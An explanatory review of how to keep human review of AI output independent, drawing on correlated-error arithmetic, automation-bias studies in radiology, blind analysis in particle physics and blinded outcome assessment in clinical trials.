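# Keeping human review of AI output independent: blinding, judging first and cognitive forcing

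## Why a reviewer who has seen the answer is a weaker check

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI system has produced, such as a diagnosis, a fact-check or a piece of code, before anyone acts on it. In the most common arrangement, AI as adviser, the system recommends an answer and one person accepts or overrules it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the usual reasons for keeping that person even when the AI is as accurate as an expert. A human can answer for a decision legally and ethically, people expect someone to audit AI output, and the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. AI developers have a further reason to keep human reviewers, because human judgements help to train and test new models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, warn that a reviewer's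 mistakes can therefore be trained into the next system.

Having a named person make the decision may be enough for accountability. Catching errors is harder because the reviewer has to be right when the AI is wrong. Even a reviewer with an excellent overall record catches none of the AI's errors if they make the same ones, and reviewers who see the AI's answer before judging tend to repeat its mistakes. The most direct remedy is blind review, in which the reviewer judges without seeing the AI's answer or some other specified information.

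### How often both are wrong

Suppose an AI is wrong on a share p of cases and a reviewer is wrong on a share q of the same cases. If one being wrong on a case does not make the other more likely to be wrong on it, the two have independent errors, and both are wrong on a share pq. In general there is a second term:

P(both wrong) = pq + r·√(p(1−p)·q(1−q))

Here r is the correlation between the two judges' errors, and the formula is the definition of a correlation, rearranged. If each judge scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the covariance of the two scores is the share of cases on which both are wrong, minus pq. Shi and colleagues call this covariance the excess joint error. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)), gives r.

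Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of cases and a reviewer is wrong on 20%. With r = 0, both are wrong on 2% of cases, so the reviewer misses 20% of the AI's errors. With r = 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.12, or 3.6 percentage points. Both are then wrong on 5.6% of cases, so the reviewer misses 56% of the AI's errors.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Both wrong | Share of the AI's errors the reviewer misses | Reviewer's error rate where the AI is right |
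|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 32% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 56% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 80% | 13% |
| 0.67 | 10.0% | 100% | 11% |

The reviewer's overall error rate is 20% in every row, so an employer who tested only the reviewer's overall accuracy would not notice the difference. With these error rates, the correlation can be at most about 0.67, which occurs when the reviewer errs on every case the AI gets wrong.

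The arithmetic best fits questions with two possible answers, because two judges who are both wrong must then agree. When more answers are possible, they can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement may still alert someone. The 56% is then an upper limit on the errors that go undetected.

A correlation of about 0.3 between human and model errors is realistic. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 lay participants and four AI models to judge separately whether photographs of the kind used in civil disputes were authentic or AI-generated. Across 999 images, human correctness correlated with each model's correctness at between 0.26 and 0.34. The models correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, although they came from three different developers. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images, compared with about 9.9% if their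 errors had been independent. Adding three more models to check the first would therefore have helped much less than adding three independent checks.

### Influence and common causes

The participants in that experiment never saw the models' answers, so the correlation cannot have come from people copying the AI. Human and AI errors can coincide through influence, when the reviewer sees the AI's output before judging and is swayed by it. They can also coincide through common causes, when the human and the AI find the same cases hard or rely on the same faulty information.

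When the AI and the reviewer find the same cases hard, the review can be much weaker, even if neither sees the other's answer. Suppose the AI is still wrong on 10% of cases and the reviewer on 20%, but a fifth of the cases are hard. On those, the AI is wrong 40% of the time and the reviewer 60%; on the easy ones, the rates are 2.5% and 10%. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 24% of the hard cases and 0.25% of the easy ones, or 5% of all cases. The reviewer then misses half of the AI's errors, and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.25.

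*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies a decades-old software engineering model by Eckhardt and Lee, in which each case has its own chance of causing a flaw and of hiding that flaw from the tester. The chance that a flaw escapes is the product of the two average chances plus the covariance of the two chances across cases, which is positive whenever the same difficulty drives both. Knight and Leveson found this effect in 27 independently written programs, which failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem concludes that independence is a property of a system and its reviewer together, so the same reviewer may be a good check on one AI system and a poor one on another.

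Shared information works in much the same way. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a human and an AI that each hold a set of cues about the right answer. Their independence depends on the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If the AI improves by picking up more cues at random from the same pool, that share stays the same on average, so greater capability alone does not make the AI more independent of the human.

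Overlap between the AI's evidence and the reviewer's also makes their agreement more persuasive than it should be. People who treat the AI's evidence as separate from their own count the shared part twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this error, known as correlation neglect, as mistaking agreement for independent corroboration. Kong and colleagues show that with enough overlap, a better AI can make people who do this less accurate, because they have more evidence to count twice.

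Blinding reviewers to the AI's answer only prevents that answer from influencing them. They can still make the same mistake as the AI if an image is blurred or a reference work they both relied on is wrong. Berger and colleagues used decisions from ten datasets to simulate the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a human and an AI judge separately and a second human decides when they disagree. The second humans had not seen the AI's answer either, but in disagreements where the AI was wrong, they decided against it only 47% of the time.

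Both sources of dependence appear in the data of Shi and colleagues, who collected judgements on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Groups of three people, working without assistance and giving their most common answer, were right on 62.5% of the questions. The AI model, a version of Anthropic's Sonnet, was right on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22%. The groups were right on only 36.7% of the questions the model got wrong. The model's answers can't have influenced the groups, who hadn't seen them.

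Other groups saw up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short explanation supporting it. Their accuracy was 20.6% on the questions the model got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, because the assisted groups did 7.3 points better where the model was right. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% would be expected if the model's suggestions influenced people, but the comparison is observational. The researchers could not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, and they scored everyone against the model's standalone answers, which sometimes differed from the suggestions raters saw.

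### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 reader study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, is a cleaner demonstration of influence. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, the standard system for describing breast-imaging findings. The category helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was the work of an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

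Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers were right 81.3% of the time with a correct suggestion and 24.8% with a wrong one. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The most experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced readers gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill at the task a two.

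Since the researchers had decided which suggestions would be wrong, the errors did not come from a model struggling with difficult images. Unless the 12 mammograms also happened to be unusually hard, the fall in accuracy is mostly due to the influence of the wrong suggestions. The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because the 80% figure is the radiologists' accuracy with a correct suggestion on the screen, which may itself have helped, and not their unaided accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. The study shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how many cancers would be missed in practice.

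An eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews does include an unaided baseline. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed the cancer, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader detects) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also made fewer fixations and had shorter gazes when the AI had failed to flag a cancer. The study was small and its test set deliberately included a high share of AI errors, but it suggests that a missing prompt can mislead a reader as well as a wrong one can.

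In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and anchoring

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, especially where the person would have been right alone. A reviewer who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake unaided, so *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of reviewers checking legal requirements with an AI assistant, counts the cases in which assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the same item right. It found some, but the assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than either the AI or unassisted people. People can evidently achieve complementarity, where two judges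 together are more accurate than either alone, even when they can see the AI's answer.

The opposite error, under-reliance, is also common. It means rejecting correct AI output in favour of one's own wrong answer. Berger and colleagues found that when correct AI advice conflicted with people's own judgement, they adopted it only 34% of the time. Kong and colleagues analysed a dataset of 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the optimal weight. GPT-4o, the stronger model, did better alone than people did with its help.

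Anchoring is the tendency for a value or answer seen early to influence a later judgement. In an AI-first workflow, the reviewer sees the AI's answer from the start and is likely to anchor on it. In a human-first workflow, the reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's, so the AI's answer can't influence that first judgement. But the reviewer may then anchor on their own answer and give too little weight to good advice from the AI. Judging first can therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right.

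### What to hide and what to compare

A designer of a review procedure can hide or reorder several things:

- the AI's answer, either for good or until the reviewer has committed to one;
- the confidence score, which is the AI's stated or computed probability that its answer is right;
- the rationale;
- the ranking, where the AI offers several candidates and the reviewer could see which it prefers;
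- the order of work, that is, who judges first and when each piece of information reaches the reviewer.

A related device is the cognitive forcing function, a step such as a delay that makes the person reason before accepting a suggestion.

Researchers disagree about what to hide. After the mammography study, Dratsch proposed showing readers more, including the probability of each output and an explanation of the system's reasoning, RSNA reports. Shi and colleagues instead hid the confidence scores of their candidate answers and shuffled the order, on the grounds that people defer to a visible favourite. People still rarely spotted the right candidate. In a test of detecting lies by AI models, when the model's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of the responses that picked from the list picked the right one. This may be partly because the answer the model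 ranks highest can also seem the most plausible to a person, wherever it appears on the screen.

A comparison of these procedures needs to measure four outcomes: accuracy, reliance, effort and acceptance. Accuracy should be reported separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, or a result like 62.5% against 61.7% will look like no effect. Reliance has to cover both over-reliance and under-reliance, because a reviewer can avoid all over-reliance by ignoring the AI. Effort includes time and any additional reviewers. In the eye-tracking study, according to AuntMinnie, examinations with four or more AI prompts took 34 seconds to read, against 25 seconds for those with none. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in completion time did not consistently improve accuracy. Acceptance is whether reviewers will tolerate the procedure and follow it properly. A radiologist can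 comply with a human-first rule by typing an arbitrary answer to unlock the AI's, but the review is then AI-first in practice.

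## Blind analysis in experimental physics

In a blind analysis, physicists finish analysing the data before they can see the result. Particle physicists took up the practice around 1990, though a few researchers had hidden results from themselves much earlier. A measurement depends on many judgements, such as which data to discard, how to correct for the instruments and when to stop checking. A physicist who can see the result may make those judgements differently.

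### Stopping when the answer looks right

In *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, a 2003 talk for statisticians, Barlow describes how checking an analysis can go wrong. A physicist extracts a result and compares it with accepted theory or other experiments. If the result disagrees, the physicist looks for a bug in the analysis, probably finds one, fixes it and carries on until the agreement is acceptable. Each fix may be correct. The mistake is to stop looking once the result agrees, because any remaining errors stay in it.

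In their 2005 review, *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common kind of bias in their field. They also describe a bias in choosing cuts, the rules that decide which recorded events to keep. Suppose a physicist looking for a new particle has 2,500 background events and applies ten cuts, each of which should keep 90% of the events it receives. About 872 should remain. If the physicist picks each cut with the result in view, and each keeps 1% more events than it should, about 963 remain. Although there is no particle, the excess of 91 is three times the expected random fluctuation of about 30 (√872). Klein and Roodman add that finding cuts with that much bias would take some effort.

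Evidence that such biases have distorted published results is at best suggestive. Four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s were about 17 km/s too low. One speculative explanation, from a 1957 post-mortem that Klein and Roodman quote, is that an investigator searches for errors "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!"

Klein and Roodman also examined measurements of four quantities in particle physics, including the lifetime of the neutron. They compared each measurement with the average published before it and with the average accepted in 2004. For each comparison they calculated χ², the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the square of the measurement's stated uncertainty. If the uncertainties are right, χ² should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of measurements. It was 131.2 for 83 degrees of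 freedom around the earlier averages and 249.7 for about 82 around the modern ones, so the measurements were closer to what physicists believed at the time than to the values they accept now. But Klein and Roodman chose which four quantities to examine, and experiments that used the same technique may have shared an unrecognised fault, which could also have made their results agree and which blinding cannot remove.

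Results can also agree too well. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (2003) cites measurements of B meson lifetimes with a χ² of 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom, which would occur by chance only 1.5% of the time if agreement that close or closer is counted. Another example that physicists often cite, a fit to solar neutrino data with a χ² of 70.2 for 81 degrees of freedom, is much weaker, since chance would produce agreement that close about one time in five. Overstated uncertainties would also lower χ², and Barlow complains in the same talk that physicists inflate theirs and call them "conservative".

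Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, found that unblinded studies tend to report larger effects than blinded ones. Physicists have little evidence of that kind, because few teams repeat a large experiment closely enough to compare blinded with unblinded results. Klein and Roodman concede that they do not know whether bias has affected measurements in their field. They recommend blinding partly because nobody can estimate the size of such a bias and include it in the stated uncertainty.

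### Hiding a number

Frank Dunnington used one of the earliest blinding methods in a 1932 measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. The calculation required the exact angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington asked a machinist to set this angle near, but not exactly at, 340°, and measured it accurately only when the rest of the work was ready to publish. Dunnington warned in the paper that it is "easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value".

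Modern experiments are usually too complex to hide behind one dimension of the apparatus, so physicists put the secret into the software. The KTeV experiment, which measured a slight difference between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons, had its fitting program report

hidden value = s × true value + C

where C was a secret random constant and s was secretly either +1 or −1. The team wanted a precision of 1 to 2 parts in 10,000 and drew C from a bell curve with a width of about 60 parts in 10,000, wide enough to cover earlier results and predictions. The physicists could still test their corrections and see how much each one changed the answer. Because of s, they could not see whether it went up or down.

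KTeV also had to remove the secret sign early so that the team could fully evaluate systematic errors, which shift the whole result and do not average out. The constant remained hidden until a week before the team announced the result.

The physicist Luis Alvarez is often credited with an early proposal for blind analysis. *Stanford group shows apparent evidence for quarks* (Physics Today, 1977) reported that William Fairbank and two collaborators believed they had found fractional electric charges on two levitated niobium balls, which would have been evidence of free quarks. As physicists usually tell the story, Alvarez suggested that the group add secret random numbers to its measured charges and subtract them only after settling every correction. This would have prevented anyone from favouring a correction because it brought a charge closer to a third of an electron's.

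A team that holds its own secret offset could look at it early. The muonium experiment described in *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) therefore encrypts its offset, hides the display of the instrument that uses it, and leaves the encrypted file with someone outside the collaboration until the analysis is complete.

### Hiding part of the data

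A search for a rare event needs a different method, because the result may depend on a handful of events. The E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which looked for a forbidden kaon decay, introduced the hidden signal region, often called a box. Physicists first use simulation to find where real signals would appear, and hide all data in a somewhat larger region. They use events outside the box to choose their cuts and to predict how many background events should lie inside. They look at the hidden data only after completing these steps. E791 found no events in its box and reported an upper limit on how often the decay can happen.

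This only works if the physicists know where the signal should be and can estimate the background without looking. It can also hide an unexpected result. Klein and Roodman recount an anecdote from the physicist Burton Richter, who was looking for a rare pion decay. An earlier experiment had put its frequency below about one in a million, so Richter's group concentrated on reducing backgrounds. After hearing that physicists at CERN had seen the decay at around one in 10,000, Richter looked in the right place and found a signal that had been visible since the first day.

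Teams can reduce that danger by developing the analysis on a sample of the real data. LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, tuned one search on 10% of its data and then left that sample out of the final result. Simulated data would reveal even less about the answer, but physicists seldom trust a simulation enough to build a whole analysis on it. Tuning on a sample mainly prevents people from fitting their cuts to random fluctuations. Klein and Roodman recommend leaving the sample out of the final calculation if it exceeds about 30% of the data.

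### When to unblind, and what may change afterwards

The BaBar collaboration, which ran a large experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, had reservations about blinding at first but made it standard. Its best-known measurement compared how B mesons and their antiparticles decay over time. Even with the numerical answer hidden, anyone could have read the difference off a graph of the two distributions, so the team reversed one of them and shifted the time axis by a secret amount. Later it simply plotted both kinds of particle together.

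BaBar also made unblinding part of its internal review. Analysts presented their work while the answer was still hidden and made any changes colleagues asked for. They unblinded when a review committee or a wider group of analysts was satisfied, so those who had done the work did not decide alone when it was finished.

Physicists disagree about whether a team may change its result after opening the box. According to a 2021 commentary from the American Physical Society, the team can then neither retract nor revise its answer. Klein and Roodman would allow a change if the box contains obvious background that a forgotten cut would have removed. The team could apply the cut, provided that it says so in the publication and assesses the statistical effect. In their view, blinding does not oblige a team to publish an answer that it knows is wrong.

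Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, argues that the checks made after unblinding are often the important ones. Some searches at the Large Hadron Collider look for deviations of a few parts in a thousand, while theorists can predict the background only to within a few percent. Unblinding is then likely to reveal deviations caused by a poor prediction, which the team has to investigate after seeing the result. This is a strong objection to strict blinding in that kind of search, but a weaker one for a measurement of a single number.

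Chekanov also suspects that blinding slows discovery, and points out that it has produced no unexpected discovery beyond the standard theory in recent decades. That record is hard to interpret because there may have been nothing to find. Chekanov concedes that the false discoveries that blinding has prevented are hard to count, since teams rarely publish them. Klein and Roodman think any delay from blinding has come only from analysts checking their work more carefully before unblinding, but they give no timings.

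### The muon experiment with a secret clock

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. The strength of that magnet depends on a number called g, which would be exactly 2 in the simplest theory. Particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise g slightly, so measuring the anomaly, (g−2)/2, precisely could reveal undiscovered particles. An experiment at Brookhaven found an anomaly that eventually differed from the theoretical prediction by about 3.5 standard deviations. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in Illinois, then moved Brookhaven's storage ring there to measure the anomaly again.

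The Muon g−2 team had an obvious result to hope for, and some members had worked on the Brookhaven experiment. In the ring, the direction of a muon's magnetism rotates relative to its direction of travel, at a frequency proportional to the anomaly. Muons decay into positrons, and the number of high-energy positrons reaching the detectors rises and falls at that frequency. The team calculates the anomaly from this frequency and a separate measurement of the magnetic field.

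A clock with a nominal frequency of 40 MHz timed the positrons. In March 2018, two scientists from outside the collaboration set the clock to a frequency that only they knew, according to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?*. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the range as 39.997 to 39.999 MHz. An analyst who assumed 40 MHz would find a muon frequency between 25 and 75 parts per million too high. Even someone who knew the range would still have an uncertainty of 50 parts per million, about 400 times that of the final measurement.

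A second layer of blinding kept the analysts independent of each other. Five teams measured the muon frequency with different methods, and each worked with its own secret software offset, so no team could adjust its answer to match another's. The order of work was as follows:

1. Each team completed its analysis, and colleagues reviewed the details and the estimated uncertainties.
2. The teams switched to a common secret offset, which let them compare results without learning the true value.
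3. They investigated the differences. In the final round, two of the seven analyses that counted towards the average needed small fixes, worth a few parts per billion.
4. The collaboration froze every part of the calculation and removed the clock offset. *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2*, a 2021 conference abstract, specifies that the decision to unblind had to be unanimous.

The first unblinding took place on a video call on 25 February 2021. Magnetics Magazine's *Game Changer* reports that two leading members opened an envelope containing the clock frequency and entered it into their computers. The result agreed with Brookhaven's.

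In *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) list three problems they had found in their collaboration's earlier results, namely a detector effect, a poorly modelled magnetic field and a sign error. The three corrections all happened to go in the same direction, and together they moved the two earlier results by 50 and 98 parts per billion. The team settled the corrections before unblinding the new data, so outsiders have less reason to suspect it of adjusting the old results to match the new one. Blinding does not catch every mistake, however, since the sign error had survived an earlier blind analysis.

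The final value, published in 2025, was 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. It agreed with the earlier measurements and, this time, with the theoretical prediction. That prediction had changed because theorists replaced an estimate based on conflicting collision data with one computed from first principles. CERN Courier's *Fermilab's final word on muon g-2* (2025) describes the anomaly as severely undermined but not yet settled.

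Blinding makes it hard to attribute the agreement between the Fermilab and Brookhaven results to wishful analysis. But the experiments shared a ring and a basic technique, so an unknown flaw in the ring or the technique could have affected both results.

### What reviewers of AI output can borrow

People who check AI output also have a reason to stop checking when their answer matches the AI's. They are likely to move on at that point, though they would probably look again if the answers differed. The mammogram readers whose gazes were shorter when the AI had missed a cancer may have been doing something similar.

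In the earlier example, the AI was wrong on 10% of cases and the reviewer on 20%, and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raised the share that both got wrong from 2% to 5.6%. On questions with two possible answers, it also lowers the share on which they disagree from 26% to 18.8%. A reviewer who rechecks only the disagreements therefore rechecks fewer cases and never rechecks that 5.6%, even if the first judgement was blind. The physicists' remedy would be to decide, before comparing the two judgements, how much checking each case gets, and to record any changes made afterwards.

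Hiding the result transfers less well to AI review, because physicists hide their own result, while a blinded reviewer cannot see another judge's. Roodman argues that agreement with earlier results contains no real information about whether an analysis is internally correct, so a physicist loses little by not seeing it. An AI's answer may be right where the reviewer is wrong, so hiding it withholds useful evidence. An offset also lets the physicist examine almost everything else, but a reviewer cannot check AI-written code without reading it.

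Klein and Roodman note that none of their techniques suits an analysis in which people inspect events one at a time and accept or reject each, which is how most reviewers of AI output work. A physics collaboration may also unblind only once in several years, whereas a reviewer who sees the AI's answer after every case soon learns what answers it tends to give, and can begin the next case with an expectation that blinding does not remove.

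## Blinded outcome assessment in clinical trials

Most reviewers of AI output judge cases one at a time, as do the people who assess outcomes in clinical trials. A trial randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo or standard care, and an assessor then judges how each patient fared. An assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may judge them more optimistically. Medicine has better evidence on this bias than physics does, because two people can assess the same patient, one knowing the treatment and the other not.

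### Whom a trial can blind

A trial can blind patients, their clinicians and the outcome assessors to which treatment each patient receives. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* explains that patients who know their treatment may follow the protocol less closely or seek other care outside the trial, and that clinicians who know it may give some patients more attention. These behaviours can change the outcome itself, whereas an assessor usually only judges it, for example from a radiograph or a healing wound. This makes the assessor the closest parallel to a reviewer of AI output, who also has a case to judge and information that suggests a conclusion.

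An AI's answer may influence a reviewer more than knowing the treatment influences a trial assessor, because the answer is a full judgement of the case and the treatment is only a hint about the outcome. Trials are also partly protected against errors with a common cause. A blurred radiograph can mislead a blinded assessor, but such mistakes should fall about equally on both groups and favour neither treatment. AI review lacks this protection, because the same blurred image can lead the AI and the reviewer to the same mistake.

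### The same patients, assessed twice

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, looked for trials in which blinded and non-blinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. They obtained usable data from 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the trials studied surgery or another procedure, and most of the outcomes required judgement. In some trials, a minority of patients had only one kind of assessment.

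The team compared the assessors with a ratio of odds ratios. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and failure means a wound has not healed. The blinded assessor counts 40 failures in the treated group and 50 in the control group. The odds of failure are 40/60, or 0.67, with treatment and 50/50, or 1, without it, so the odds ratio is 0.67. The non-blinded assessor also counts 50 failures in the control group but only 30 in the treated group. The odds of failure with treatment are then 30/70, so the odds ratio is 0.43.

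ratio of odds ratios = non-blinded odds ratio / blinded odds ratio = 0.43 / 0.67 = 0.64

A ratio below 1 means the non-blinded assessor made the treatment look better. The pooled ratio for the 21 trials was also 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe as an average exaggeration of 36%. That percentage applies to the odds ratio. In the example, the apparent benefit doubles, from 10 failures prevented per 100 patients to 20.

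In the example, ten disputed patients out of 200 are enough to produce the difference. In the real trials, even fewer were typically enough, since reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two assessors agreed about a median of 78% of patients. Most of their disagreements must have cancelled out, and the bias came from a small surplus in one direction. A hospital that checked only how often its reviewers agreed could easily miss such a bias.

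Non-blinded assessors were also more lenient with both groups, counting 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups.

Results varied widely around the average. The non-blinded assessors were more favourable to the treatment in 15 of the 21 trials, and the individual ratios ran from 0.02 to 14.4, so the team advises against using 36% as a correction factor. The two assessors could also differ in ways other than blinding. Some worked at different times or belonged to different professions, and in some trials one inspected a wound while the other saw a photograph. The team checked for five such problems and found at least one in every trial, though the problems did not clearly affect the results. The researchers who scored these problems worked from copies of the trial reports in which colleagues had blanked out every comparison between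 the assessors.

The same group later studied outcomes measured on a scale, such as the severity of an illness, and outcomes measured as the time until an event. For the time-to-event outcomes, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) compared hazard ratios, which measure how fast events occur in one group relative to the other.

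| Outcome | Trials pooled | Comparison of non-blinded with blinded assessors | Result (95% interval) | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | Ratio of odds ratios | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 36% |
| Scale | 16 | Difference in effect size, in standard deviations | −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.06) | 68% |
| Time to event, standard comparisons | 7 | Ratio of hazard ratios | 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) | 27% |
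| Time to event, oral against intravenous drug | 4 | Ratio of hazard ratios | 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82) | Reversed |

The percentages are not comparable. The 68% for scales is high partly because the blinded assessors found a small effect, 0.34 standard deviations, and the non-blinded assessors found one 0.23 larger. If the blinded effect had been 0.8, the same difference would have exaggerated it by 29%.

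The four trials in the last row compared an oral drug for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection, with the same drug given into a vein. Non-blinded assessors tended to favour the older, intravenous version, perhaps because they expected it to work better. The 27% in the row above excludes these four trials. With all 11 trials included, the ratio was 0.88, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.12, which is inconclusive. Excluding the four is reasonable, because the team had found the same reversal in a retinitis trial in its 2012 review, but it means the 27% is based on only seven trials. If expectation explains the reversal, a reviewer who distrusts an AI system could be biased against its correct answers in the same way.

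Searches extended to 2024 added more trials. Across 43 trials with 7,055 patients, covering both yes-or-no and scale outcomes, the pooled ratio of odds ratios is 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 29% on average.

### Blinded trials compared with other trials

Few trials use two sets of assessors, and those that do may be unusual. The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2020), therefore used ordinary trials. The researchers started from Cochrane reviews, which combine trials of the same medical question into meta-analyses, and kept the meta-analyses that included both blinded and non-blinded trials. Within each one, they compared the odds ratios of the non-blinded trials with those of the blinded trials, and then averaged the comparisons.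 The dataset contained 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials.

They found no average difference. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18) across 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials. Blinding clinicians made no clear difference either, nor did blinding patients who reported their own outcomes, although the ratio for patients was 0.91 with a wider interval (0.61 to 1.34).

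When two people assess the same patients, the treatment and care are identical, so a difference between the assessments comes mainly from the assessors. However, the result may not apply to other trials. MetaBLIND covers a much broader range of medicine, but its blinded and non-blinded trials also differ in their patients, their care and the quality of their methods. Any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of blinding or could hide one.

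Moustgaard and colleagues did not expect their result, and they offer three possible explanations without choosing between them: blinding may matter less on average than researchers believed, comparisons between trials may be unreliable, or the estimates may be too imprecise. They would normally expect such comparisons to overstate the importance of blinding, because trials with non-blinded assessors tend to have other flaws that inflate benefits. But trials run under everyday conditions, with varied patients and little control over how they take the treatment, may use blinding less often and find smaller benefits, which would hide exaggeration by their assessors. Assessors in "blinded" trials may also have learned which treatment patients received. The sample of trials could be unrepresentative, since reviewers may be more willing to combine blinded and non-blinded trials whose results already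 look alike.

Two problems undermine MetaBLIND's finding about patients, but not its finding about assessors. Of the 132 trials in its analysis of patients who reported their own outcomes, 68 tested how well people recalled information, which has doubtful relevance to most clinical trials. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, either the blinded or the non-blinded side had no more than two trials.

Other comparisons between trials have also found little effect of blinding assessors. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four earlier studies, which mixed objective and subjective outcomes, and found a ratio of 1.01. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found a ratio of 1.00 for assessors across 858 trials, with a narrow interval of 0.94 to 1.07. The same study did find differences when patients or clinicians were not blinded,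 so comparisons between trials can sometimes detect an effect of blinding. However, it concerned harms, and an assessor who hopes that a drug will work may have no comparable expectation about its side effects. *The impact of blinding on trial results* concluded with low certainty from comparisons between trials that non-blinded assessors may exaggerate benefits, and with moderate certainty from comparisons within trials that they probably do.

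A true ratio of 0.9, an exaggeration of 10%, lies inside the intervals of MetaBLIND, the 2012 review and the larger pool of 43 trials, so the results conflict less than the headline figures of 36% and zero suggest. MetaBLIND is hard to reconcile with an average exaggeration of 36% in ordinary trials, though exaggeration that large could still occur in particular settings. The comparisons within trials are more relevant to AI review, because the question there is whether a person judges the same case differently after learning something about it. Those comparisons show that this can happen, but MetaBLIND is a reason not to assume that it happens wherever blinding is missing.

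### Subjective outcomes and assessors with a stake

Observer bias can only arise where assessing an outcome involves some judgement. An assessor's hopes might change a rating of how well a patient can walk, but would not be expected to change whether the patient has died. In the 2012 review, the trials with the most subjective outcomes had a ratio of 0.55 (0.32 to 0.95), against 0.93 (0.56 to 1.54) for moderately subjective ones. This is the expected pattern, but a formal test found no significant association with subjectivity (P = 0.27). MetaBLIND found no clear trend either, and its ratios moved slightly in the opposite direction, from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most.

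Bias may also grow when assessors want a particular result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues scored how involved each non-blinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough measure of that wish, and found no association with the size of the bias. Among the 43 trials, the ratio was lower in industry-funded trials, at 0.57, which fits the idea better, but funding is weak evidence of what an individual assessor wanted.

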